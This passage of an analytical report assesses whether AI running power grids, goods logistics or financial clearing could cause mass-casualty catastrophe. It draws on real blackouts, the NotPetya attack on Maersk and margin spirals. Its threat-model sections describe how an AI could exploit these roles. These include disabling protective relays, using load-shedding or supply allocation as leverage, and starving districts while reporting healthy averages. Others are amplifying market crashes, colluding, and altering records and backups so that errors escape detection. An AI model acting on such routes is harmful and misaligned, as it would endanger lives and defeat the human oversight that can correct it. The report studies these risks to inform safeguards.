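Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with only small links to its neighbours. Just after midnight on 15 February, generators were failing faster than ERCOT could compensate. Its operators ordered the first load shedding at 1:20 a.m., and by 2:00 a.m. had told local companies to disconnect 10,500 megawatts, about a sixth of total demand.

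In between, the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 cycles a second, a level at which relays at many power stations would disconnect their generators after nine minutes. It stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed for nine minutes, the grid would have lost about 17,000 megawatts more, over a quarter of what it was still generating. ERCOT said Texas had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a blackout that could have lasted months, NBC DFW reported.

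That figure is right for the time left before those generators would have disconnected, but whether the whole grid would then have collapsed is less certain. FERC and NERC wrote only that the loss could "potentially" have blacked out all of Texas. If the frequency had fallen slightly further, another set of relays would have automatically disconnected 5% of demand, which might have stabilised the grid or caused new faults. The "months" are also a warning about how long restoration could have taken, not a measured time.

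**Spain and Portugal, April 2025.** Unlike Texas, which avoided total collapse, mainland Spain and Portugal blacked out completely on 28 April 2025, in a cascade that took about 90 seconds according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a 49-member panel to investigate, chaired by experts from two operators the blackout had not affected. In its final report (ENTSO-E, 2026), the panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. Generators disconnected as the voltage rose, which pushed it higher still.

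Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, note that the panel pointed to the grid's inability to control excessive voltage, and that the government and some experts rejected some critics' claim that Spain's reliance on renewable energy was to blame. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that 13 of the panel's 23 recommendations deal directly with the causes, and that the panel's experts thought existing technology was enough to carry them out.

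Restarting went fairly quickly, although some of the first black starts failed and certain lines kept disconnecting. According to Power Peak Digest, Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22 the next morning, after about 12 hours, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 16. WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*, a summary of the Spanish government's inquiry, dates the end of the restoration to 14:36, about 26 hours after the collapse. The later time appears to include restoring supply to customers as well as repairing the main network.

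Recovery from the Iberian blackout is the best recent evidence that engineers can restart an entire grid within about a day. But conditions were favourable, since the weather was mild, the equipment was largely intact, and Spain could draw power from France and Morocco. In February 2021, by contrast, Texas had frozen power stations and little outside help.

### How many people a months-long blackout would kill

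No large country has been without electricity for months, so every estimate of how many people would die is an extrapolation. The most famous estimate is that 90% of Americans would die within a year. It comes from a 2008 hearing of the US House Armed Services Committee about electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that could damage electrical equipment over a wide area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which 90% of the population dies within a year, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress had set up to study the threat, answered that the figure was in the correct range.

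Graham reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time, could probably survive in a basically rural economy without modern infrastructure. This is a rough guess about how many people the land could support if nobody restored anything. It leaves out how quickly people would die, how much power engineers could bring back, and what governments would do in the meantime. The scenario also includes damage to other electronics, so it would overstate the effect of a blackout alone. The figure comes from a novel and one expert's judgement that the novel was plausible, though people often cite it as a finding of the commission.

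Another approach extends the death rate from a real blackout. In Texas, 210 deaths among 4.5 million people works out to about 1.2 per 100,000 people a day if everyone lost power for the full four days, or 2.3 if the average was two days. This is close to the rate in New York in 2003. If the whole United States, with about 340 million people, lost power, 4,000 to 8,000 people would die each day at these rates. The total would reach a million after four to eight months.

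The rates could be too high for a milder season, because cold caused many of the deaths in Texas. But they could be far too low for a long blackout, because they come from places where help was nearby and most people regained power within days. If the daily toll began at the lower Texas rate and doubled every week, it would pass a million in just over five weeks.

Puerto Rico is the closest thing to a real test of how many people a long blackout would kill. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and some homes waited almost eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University, commissioned by the island's government, estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018 in a population of about 3.3 million, including deaths from the storm itself. That is roughly 90 per 100,000 people. The same rate in the US would mean about 300,000 deaths,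 which is below the threshold for a catastrophe and nearly a thousand times lower than Graham's figure.

A national blackout would probably be worse than that. Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and many residents left. A whole country without power would have less outside help and nowhere nearby to send people, and the blackout would also disrupt food and fuel deliveries. But crews could build electrical islands around some cities long before they restored the whole grid, and supply hospitals and waterworks first. So a million deaths is plausible if most of a very large country goes without power for several months, but there is little support for a death rate near 90%.

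### What AI does in control rooms

Grids relied on automation long before modern AI, so an automatic system does not necessarily use AI. Relays follow fixed settings, and conventional software works out how much each power station should generate. The AI that operators have begun to add is mostly machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that engineers wrote.

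ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes in detail how one large grid operator uses AI. ERCOT's tools forecast how much charge batteries will hold and how much power certain large, flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. Staff view the forecasts on an internal website. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in the data that go into its dispatch software. These errors had caused most of the anomalies in its market prices, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under its existing checks.

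| Task | Who or what did it at ERCOT in August 2025 | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting batteries and large customers | Machine learning, alongside other methods | Advises |
| Deciding what to do in an emergency | Operators | None yet; language models a possible adviser |
| Setting the output of power stations | Conventional software, under operators' supervision | None yet; machine learning a possible way to speed up related safety calculations |
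| Holding frequency and protecting equipment | Governors and relays with fixed settings | None |

AI had therefore reached only the first of the five levels of delegation. ERCOT said adoption was slow because operators hesitate to trust recommendations they can't explain, much of the data is incomplete or scattered, and few staff have training in machine learning. NERC security standards also make it hard to use cloud computing for the most sensitive systems. ERCOT thought language models could one day recommend load shedding in an emergency, but noted that they lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to the physics of power systems.

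*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the operator of the grid in much of the eastern United States, describes experiments with AI and says that its potential "will not be fully realized overnight". In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published nonbinding principles for using AI in industrial control. They advise companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to make sure that equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails.

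These documents are old by the standards of AI, and control rooms may have gone further by late 2026. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes an expert at the Electric Power Research Institute as saying that executives who had doubted AI five years earlier were now using it in new projects. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on energy, water, health care and other sectors, found that infrastructure organisations were adopting AI faster than they were developing ways to check it.

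Thapa and colleagues also describe "shadow AI", in which staff use AI tools that their organisation has not approved, for example to diagnose a fault. They warn that people under time pressure may accept a plausible recommendation without checking it. Either habit could lead a control room to delegate more to AI than it officially allows. But their survey reviews published research and does not measure how often either happens, so it is not evidence that grids have already passed the first level of delegation.

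### Is the grid a chokepoint?

A short blackout kills people, but too few to meet the threshold for a catastrophe. If the whole United States lost power for four days and people died at the Texas rates from the first hour, between 16,000 and 32,000 would die. A blackout becomes a catastrophe only if it affects a very large population for months, or if the death rate climbs steeply.

It would also be hard for one failure to affect so many people. North America has three main grids with only small links between them, and the 2003 blackout cut off about a tenth of the load on the largest. According to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, the collapse of the Iberian grid in 2025 caused only brief disturbances in a small area of southwest France. An AI that ran one control room could black out a region, but a months-long national blackout would probably require AI to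 run many control rooms and fail in all of them.

A blackout can take effect before anyone can veto it. A person has little chance of stopping a cascade that lasts 90 seconds, whether AI or something else began it. Power can usually be restored, but the deaths a blackout causes are irreversible. Lasting damage to equipment is closer to irreversible than the blackout itself, because a new transformer can take years to arrive.

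Relays are an important protection against damage to grid equipment because they act on local measurements, without a command from the control room. If an AI that set the output of power stations gave a bad order, relays would still disconnect most equipment before it was ruined. This might cause a blackout, but engineers could repair it in days. If the same AI also controlled the relays, one flawed system could both cause the fault and disable the protection against it.

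Few functions give as much leverage over others as running an electricity grid, because water supply, hospitals and communications all need electricity. Operators can also cut off some customers while supplying others, as they do during load shedding, so whoever controls a grid could in principle use it to apply pressure.

That power is limited as long as people can take back the controls. ERCOT does not own the lines in Texas, so its operators shed load by instructing other companies, whose staff could have refused an absurd order. An AI in ERCOT's position would depend on the same people unless those companies had also handed the work to AI. Crews who can operate switches by hand could reconnect a city, which would make the threat hard to sustain.

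For grids, the answer therefore changes between the fourth and fifth levels of delegation. An AI at the fourth level could still cause a deadly regional blackout, but a trained crew could disconnect it, restart the grid by hand and restore most of the supply within days. At the fifth level, nobody could do that quickly. Restarting a grid is especially vulnerable to the loss of skill that Park and colleagues describe, because crews almost never have to do it and can stay in practice only through drills. If AI ran the grids of a very large country and no one remembered how to restart them without it, a blackout caused by a software failure could last as long as one caused by destroyed equipment, and electricity would be a chokepoint function. Giving AI control of the protective relays could have the same effect at the fourth level, because the AI could let transformers be damaged, and even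 a skilled crew can't restart a grid without working transformers.

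## Logistics of food, fuel and medicines

Logistics is the work of moving goods from the people who make them to the people who need them. Nearly everyone depends on it, as they do on electricity, but goods are easier to store than power. A stoppage therefore takes longer than a power cut to hurt anyone, and how long depends on how much stock there is and where it is.

### How goods reach people

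When a cashier scans a carton of milk, the shop's software subtracts it from the stock count. It then forecasts the next day's sales and orders more from a distribution centre, a warehouse that serves many shops. Pharmacies order from wholesalers in much the same way. Fuel travels from refineries and import terminals to depots, and tankers take it to filling stations.

Imports add more steps. A shipping line sells space on a vessel, and software at the port helps staff decide where to stack each container and when a lorry may collect it. According to the *2017 Annual Report* of Maersk, one of the world's largest container shipping lines, up to 30 parties may handle a single shipment and communicate up to 200 times about it.

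Storage costs money, so many firms work "just in time", with goods arriving shortly before they are needed. The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a review by the UK's public spending watchdog, found that British food retailers hold little or no stock on site. Manufacturers and cold stores, which handle about half the food people eat in the UK, hold somewhat more.

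### How long stocks would last

Finland has planned for interrupted supplies for decades and the UK much less, so the two countries give a rough range of buffer times.

| Supply | United Kingdom | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Food | About three days of food that needs no cooking, in 66% of homes | About nine months of grain in government reserves |
| Fuel | Most filling stations ran dry within about a week when protesters blockaded refineries and depots in September 2000 | A government target of about five months of imported fuel |
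| Medicines | Six extra weeks, which ministers asked suppliers to hold in 2018 in case the UK left the EU without a deal | Three to ten months of many essential medicines, which the law requires firms to hold |

Both food figures come from the National Audit Office, but the British one measures what people have at home, while Finland's grain still has to reach a mill, a bakery and a shop. Sweden has also begun to build grain reserves and is considering mobile mills to process them. National reserves help if a port closes or a harvest fails, but if the system that sends out lorries fails, people can rely only on what has already reached homes, shops and hospitals.

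Adults can survive for weeks without food if they have water. Ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 survived 46 to 73 days. They were fairly young men with medical attention, and infants and frail people would die much sooner. Even so, if a country's food deliveries stopped completely, it would probably have several weeks before a million people died.

A shortage of some medicines can kill much faster. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar, and without injections they usually die within days or weeks. The International Diabetes Federation estimates that more than nine million people have the condition. A failure that cut off insulin to about one in nine of them for long enough could reach the threshold of a million deaths, though they live all over the world and many keep several weeks' supply at home.

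### When goods stopped moving

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through an update to a tax program and disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk. The US and British governments later attributed the software to the Russian military. Maersk could not take new orders, and some of the 76 port terminals run by its subsidiary APM Terminals became congested, according to Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017). Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* puts the number of affected terminals at 17.

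Maersk's ships still worked after the NotPetya malware attack, but the company could not distribute their loads or take on new cargo, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), which draws on the journalist Andy Greenberg's account. An extract from Greenberg in Longreads' *Russian malware is really killin it lately* (2018) describes how the gate system failed at the company's New Jersey terminal and hundreds of lorries queued for miles until police told the drivers to leave.

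Maersk's staff kept goods moving by hand, using Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). All the terminals were operating again within about five days, according to Fortune (2017). Maersk's chairman later said that staff and partners had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would normally expect to take six months.

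The attack wiped all but one copy of the data that Maersk needed to rebuild its network. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived by luck, because a blackout had disconnected the server there before the malware could reach it.

Shepherd reports in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that Maersk's volume fell by only about 20% and that the attack cost the company $250 million to $300 million. Fox Business reports in *Maersk Swings to Loss on Cyberattack, Oil Unit Charge* that Maersk moved 130,000 fewer containers as a result, out of more than five million in a normal quarter. The two volume figures are consistent if volume fell by a fifth for about ten days and then recovered.

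The attack on Maersk fell far short of a catastrophe because other shipping lines kept running, most of the cargo could wait, and Maersk's staff knew the business well enough to improvise. If AI had run the company's operations for years with no fallback, the staff would no longer have had that knowledge, though competitors could still have taken over some of the traffic.

In March 2021 the *Ever Given*, a container ship about 400 metres long, ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. About 12% of world trade normally passes through the canal, and several hundred ships were waiting by the time salvage crews freed the vessel. The blockage caused only delay and expense because the cargoes were intact, stocks outlasted it, and ships could go round Africa instead.

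A longer disruption began in late 2023, when attacks on shipping in the Red Sea led many vessels to take the route around Africa, which added 10 to 20 days to their journeys. In the UK this mainly raised prices and did not cut supply much, according to the government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024).

In April and May 2021, during a wave of COVID-19, hospitals in Delhi and elsewhere in India ran out of medical oxygen. Some had only hours of supply left when they appealed for help, and patients died after deliveries failed to arrive. Volunteers who collected press reports counted several hundred such deaths. The number is disputed, and in July the national government told parliament that the states had reported no deaths specifically due to a lack of oxygen.

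The shortage was largely a distribution problem. Much of the oxygen came from steel plants and other factories in eastern India, far from Delhi, and there were too few of the special tankers that carry it as a very cold liquid. The national government set a quota for each state. On 22 April it said that it had allocated 6,822 tonnes a day to 20 states, slightly more than their demand of 6,785 tonnes, but hospitals were begging for oxygen on social media.

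Of the three cases, this oxygen shortage came closest to the threshold. The health minister said in early May that about 900,000 patients were on oxygen, so a complete and lasting failure of supply could have killed several hundred thousand people. The crisis eased within weeks. Factories gave up industrial oxygen, trains carried tankers across the country, air force planes flew empty ones back to be refilled, and new infections fell. Doctors and relatives had made the failure impossible to ignore, and officials could change the quotas.

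### Stopping supplies and steering them

In the Maersk and Suez cases, goods stopped moving and everyone involved could see it. An AI that controlled allocation could also do harm while goods kept moving, by sending them to the wrong places. India's quotas show that there can be a deadly shortage even when the total looks adequate.

An AI could cause people to starve without having that as a goal. Suppose a country has 100 districts of 500,000 people, and its food distributors train an AI to keep the national average of filled orders high at the lowest cost. The AI cuts deliveries to five remote districts to 40% of normal and fills every order elsewhere. The national average is still 97%, but 2.5 million people are receiving less than half their usual food.

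But people in those districts would see empty shelves within a day or two, and most healthy adults would not be at risk of death for weeks or months. They could drive to another district, phone a journalist, or buy from a shop with another supplier. To kill a million people this way, an AI would have to cut off far more than five districts, which would make the problem even more obvious.

Officials who relied on routine statistics would notice later. The UK's food ministry updates its log of supply problems every fortnight and its dashboard every month, according to the National Audit Office, although it can move faster in a crisis. Both intervals are longer than the three days that food would last in a typical prepared household. Local planners also struggle to identify vulnerable people who would need help, and these people may be the least able to raise the alarm.

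Medicines would be easier to misallocate without anyone noticing. If a region received too few blood pressure tablets, strokes would increase over the following months, and doctors might not connect them to the shortage. But pharmacists would see that their orders had gone unfilled. Weakened or contaminated medicines would be harder to spot, because the deliveries would look normal.

Noticing a shortage does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British colonial rule, killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Prices had risen beyond what rural labourers could pay, and the authorities gave priority to Calcutta and the war effort. Some historians think crop disease cut the harvest much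 more than Sen estimated. In either case, people were visibly starving in the streets, but they had no power over the officials who could have sent food.

An AI that steers food supplies could cause a catastrophe if the people it harmed could neither buy food elsewhere nor overrule it. This is much more likely in a war, a siege or a famine-prone region that depends on one aid programme than in a country with competing shops and open roads.

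### How much software already decides

Software has made routine ordering decisions for years. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, adopted a system from Blue Yonder in 2017 that makes millions of ordering decisions a day. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had moved much of its forecasting and ordering from retail staff to algorithms, and that managers had come to discourage staff from overruling them. These systems mostly use statistical forecasting and machine learning, and can take only a narrow range of actions. They work at about the third or fourth level of delegation, because orders go out unless someone steps in, and staff can still telephone a supplier.

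Container shipping has been slower to automate. In 2017 Maersk described the industry's processes as largely manual and paper-based. In 2023 shipping lines issued only around 5% of bills of lading, the documents that give a right to collect the cargo, electronically. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that all ten of the country's largest container ports used some automation, but this could mean anything from an electronic gate to a driverless crane.

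| Task | Who or what usually decides | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Restocking shops | Forecasting software, within limits set by staff | Store managers and planners |
| Routing ships and lorries | Planners who use software | Captains, drivers and dispatchers |
| Sharing out scarce goods in a crisis | Managers and officials | Senior managers, ministers and courts |

The table is a judgement based on scattered evidence, and some firms may have handed over more decisions by 2026 than it shows. Official statistics are little help because surveys generally record whether a firm uses AI, not which decisions it has handed over. Governments often lack even simpler data. The UK, for example, has no figures on how many food businesses have moved away from just-in-time supply.

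Governments may also find it hard to overrule a firm's system. The UK's food ministry told the National Audit Office that it could not direct businesses to act in an emergency. Emergency regulations under a 2004 law could introduce rationing, but nobody has tested that power in a food crisis. Norway's government, by contrast, can require firms to take part in an emergency response. In the UK, quick correction of a bad allocation would depend mostly on the firm's own employees, and that safeguard weakens if the firm no longer employs them.

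### Many firms and shared weak points

The strongest reason to doubt that logistics is a chokepoint is that nobody runs it as a whole. British supermarkets compete, and the largest has only 27.9% of the market. According to the National Audit Office, food businesses kept the country broadly supplied through COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and cyber-attacks on retailers, mostly with little government help, because they could quickly switch suppliers and buy worldwide. The ministry had never designated any food site as critical, although it is now reconsidering.

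Most firms kept working through these disruptions, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if something the firms share failed. Competing companies often buy the same software, and when criminals attacked the software supplier Blue Yonder in November 2024, they disrupted both Morrisons and the coffee chain Starbucks. NotPetya had shown the same weakness on a larger scale. It also hit the delivery company FedEx and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in all.

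Thapa and colleagues argue that AI could create new ways for failures to spread, because otherwise independent organisations may rely on the same models, data or cloud provider. These connections don't appear on maps of roads, ports and pipelines. Ten supermarkets that used one model to forecast demand might all make the same mistake on the same morning, even if they competed on price. This argument is based on reasoning, and no such failure has happened on a national scale.

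Physical routes are concentrated as well. According to the UK government, 18% of UK food, feed and drink imports come through the short crossings between Dover or Folkestone and France, as do 39% of meat imports and 42% of dairy and egg imports. The government acknowledges a gap in the evidence on how easily this traffic could move to other ports. Losing the crossings would leave the country short of some fresh food, but far from starvation, since bulk cereals mostly arrive elsewhere and the UK produces about 60% of its food by value.

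A handful of companies handle much of the world's grain trade. An AI at one of them could influence prices and shipments, but farmers would still have the grain and could sell it to others. Medicine supply is more vulnerable because competitors can't quickly replace a lost factory's output. India, a major maker of generic medicines, buys around 70% of its imported drug ingredients from China. The World Health Organization reported in 2021 that three companies controlled more than 90% of the global insulin market. In 2024 Hurricane Helene closed a North Carolina factory that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in US hospitals. Hospitals rationed fluids and regulators allowed emergency imports until the factory recovered, and the shortage did not cause mass deaths.

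### Applying the three questions

A logistics stoppage would kill on a catastrophic scale if it were nearly total, covered a large country and lasted several weeks. No software fault has caused such a stoppage. Maersk's staff needed about ten days to rebuild the global company's computers, and during an outage that long a country could ration its stocks and send soldiers to load lorries. For a catastrophe, most of a country's distributors would have to fail at once and stay down several times longer than Maersk did. A long blackout or a payment system failure could cause this, but it would be hard for one firm's AI to cause such a widespread stoppage.

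Most logistics decisions take effect slowly enough for a person to veto them. Shipments spend hours or weeks in transit, and a dispatcher can turn most of them around. A veto comes too late when a supply has almost no reserve, as with hospital oxygen, or when people have already swallowed contaminated goods. An AI that both made a medicine and ran its quality checks could do irreversible harm before anyone knew to intervene.

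Control of logistics gives considerable leverage because power stations, hospitals and repair crews need fuel and parts. Whoever allocates these supplies can serve one customer and refuse another more precisely than a grid operator can disconnect a single building. A threat to withhold supplies works only if customers can't get them elsewhere. In peacetime most can, but a government that put one AI system in charge of wartime rationing would remove many of the alternatives.

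National food and fuel distribution doesn't look like a chokepoint in 2026, mainly because so many people can still make other arrangements. It could become one even if no single firm appeared to have handed over much. If most large distributors relied on the same AI system and had dismissed the planners who could work without it, each firm might count on its rivals as a fallback, but the rivals would fail on the same day. Insulin and a few other medicines are already closer to being chokepoints, because so few companies make them and patients who run out have so little time. AI would still need authority over production or distribution at more than one of those companies to cut off enough people for a catastrophe, and the companies, regulators and patients could look for another supply until the remaining stocks ran out.

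## Financial clearing and payments

Nearly every other function relies on payments. A supermarket that can't pay its suppliers can run out of food even if the lorries are still running. Payments depend on institutions that most people never deal with, and computers have done much of this work for decades, sometimes in thousandths of a second. A failure there can destroy a great deal of money very quickly, but it would be a catastrophe in the sense used here only if the loss led to deaths.

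When a customer pays a shop by bank transfer, the customer's bank lowers one balance and the shop's bank raises another. The two banks then settle by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. Financial trades are riskier, because days or even years can pass between the deal and the last payment, and either side could go bankrupt in the meantime. Clearing houses exist to deal with that risk.

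### What a clearing house does

After two firms agree a trade, the clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so each firm has to worry only about whether the clearing house will pay. Because all the trades go through it, the clearing house can also cancel debts against each other, which is called netting. For example, if A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80, then after netting A pays 20 and B and C receive 10 each.

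| Firm | Owes | Due from others | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | Pays 20 |
| B | 90 | 100 | Receives 10 |
| C | 80 | 90 | Receives 10 |

Gross debts of 270 become one payment of 20 by A, which the clearing house splits equally between B and C.

The clearing house now bears the risk that A won't pay, so it collects money in advance. Each member deposits initial margin, which should cover the loss if the member fails and the clearing house has to sell its positions. Members whose positions lose value also pay variation margin, at least daily, and the clearing house passes it to those who gained. Every member also contributes to a shared default fund. If a member fails, the clearing house uses that member's margin first, then that member's contribution to the default fund, then some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions.

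This system has worked under strain. In 2018 a Norwegian trader's losses on electricity price bets exceeded his margin at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm by €114 million. The default fund covered most of the gap, and the other members refilled the fund within days.

Netting cancels more debt when more trades go through the same institution, so clearing tends to concentrate in a few of them. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments also required firms to clear many derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The Bank of England (2026), which supervises these institutions in the UK, reports that the country's only securities depository, which transfers ownership after a trade, settles over £1 trillion of transactions a day. That equals a year of British economic output about every three days. Payment operators also move over £400 billion a day.

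### How margin calls can deepen a fall

Margin protects the clearing house, but it can worsen a market fall. Suppose a fund holds contracts worth 1,000 and has 120 in cash, and the clearing house requires 10% margin.

1. Prices fall by 3%. The contracts are now worth 970, and the fund pays the loss of 30, which leaves it with 90.
2. The margin formula depends on how much prices have moved recently, so the rate rises to 12%. With 90 in cash, the fund can hold contracts worth only 750.
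3. The fund sells contracts worth 220, and other members in the same position sell too.
4. These sales push prices down another 2%. The fund loses 15 more and can now support only 625, so it has to sell another 110.

The cycle continues until buyers step in or members find more cash. Most of the first sale comes from the change in the rate. If the rate had stayed at 10%, the fund would have sold only 70.

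A misaligned AI could make this cycle worse. Suppose a clearing house trained an AI to set margin so that it never lost money when a member failed. The AI might learn to raise the rate sharply at the first sign of trouble. If it raised the rate to 15%, the fund would have to sell 370 at once, and the clearing house would look safer while the market collapsed.

Real margin calls have caused similar pressure. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, clearing houses worldwide raised their initial margin requirements by roughly $300 billion. In September 2022, British pension funds had to sell government bonds to meet demands for collateral. The sales lowered bond prices, which led to more demands. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds over about two weeks.

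### Four failures

Clearing houses very rarely fail, but the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation did in 1987. It guaranteed the contracts on the city's futures exchange with only about HK$15 million in capital. When share prices crashed around the world that October, many traders who had bet on rising prices could not or would not pay their margin. The stock and futures exchanges closed for four days, which gave the government, banks and brokers time to arrange a HK$2 billion loan. When trading resumed, the main share index fell by a third in one day, and the rescuers had to arrange a second loan of the same size. A levy on later trades helped repay the loans.

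In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by about 9% from the previous day's close, and roughly $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. According to US regulators, an investment firm had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange group, then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to rise, and shares recovered most of their losses within about 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Other researchers think the selling program mattered less, and US authorities later prosecuted a British trader who had been placing fake orders that day.

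Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no such safeguard on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth began running old code that sent orders without stopping. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to all eight. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and a rival took it over the next year.

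In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted CME's trading in futures on shares, government bonds, currencies, oil and other goods for more than ten hours. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it, because early information suggested that the fault would be brief. Switching would probably have shortened the halt. The failure happened over the Thanksgiving holiday, when few people were trading, and caused inconvenience but no large known losses.

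### How far AI has gone in finance

None of these failures involved AI in the modern sense. The programs at Knight and in the flash crash followed fairly simple rules, and such programs have long traded without anyone approving each order.

In October 2026, two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published a survey covering newer systems, including AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

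| What firms let AI agents do | Share of firms | Nearest level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | Advises |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Acts after approval, for those actions |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | Acts alone, within narrow limits |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | Acts alone |

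No more than 9% of participating firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe only those firms, not the whole sector. The results also don't show whether staff could still do the work without the agents, which is the difference between the fourth level of delegation and the fifth.

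Other evidence also suggests that firms are cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. In Hong Kong, 30% of the large firms that the securities regulator surveyed were already using AI agents, including for some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026).

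In its 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, found "little evidence" that anyone used generative AI for fully autonomous trading. The report lists settlement, the detection of unusual transactions and stress testing among the uses that clearing houses and similar institutions are exploring. It does not list setting margin, the most dangerous task in the example above.

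Regulators are more worried about future risks. In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, expected AI risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Committee cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

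Agents could all react in the same way. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that this could amplify a fall in prices, especially if the agents' aims had drifted from what their users intended. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She suggested that markets might need a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI caused a meltdown. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, also warned that trading agents might collude. But Hall did not call for new regulation, and argued that people have always faced the problem of agents who don't share their aims.

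Firms also depend on the same suppliers, so a shared fault could hit many of them at once. In the British survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54%. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a supplier.

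Breeden said most shoppers who use AI agents still make the final payment themselves, though technology and payment companies are working to automate that step. She doubted that a person could realistically check every action an agent takes.

### Can authorities undo financial harm?

Money is largely a set of records, so authorities can repair many financial disasters by decree, which would not fix a burnt-out transformer. They can close a market, cancel trades, guarantee deposits and create new money. In March 1933, after a wave of bank failures, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States. Sound banks began to reopen a week later, and people redeposited much of the cash they had withdrawn. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Regulators closed it the next morning, and by the end of the weekend the US government had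 guaranteed all its deposits.

Money that has reached someone else's account can be hard to recover. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million and won in court, until an appeals court overturned the ruling two years after the payment. The Financial Stability Board warns that people may find it difficult or impossible to undo an AI agent's actions. If an agent made thousands of such payments, courts could take years to resolve the disputes.

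Authorities also need accurate records to undo anything. A sudden stop leaves the last correct balances in place, but an AI that gradually altered balances, including in the backups, could make it impossible to prove who owned what. This is difficult to do because banks keep separate records and compare them, unless the same AI also runs the comparison.

Finally, the state has to be able to pay. Hong Kong's government had reserves to lend in 1987, and the United States can issue dollars. A poor country whose savings are abroad, or in a currency that people no longer trust, has far fewer options.

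### When payments fail

The main objection to treating financial failures as reversible is that people need food while the authorities repair the records. If wages don't arrive and cards don't work, families can't buy food, and shops can't pay for the next delivery. The UK may be more exposed than it used to be, since cash now accounts for only about a tenth of payments.

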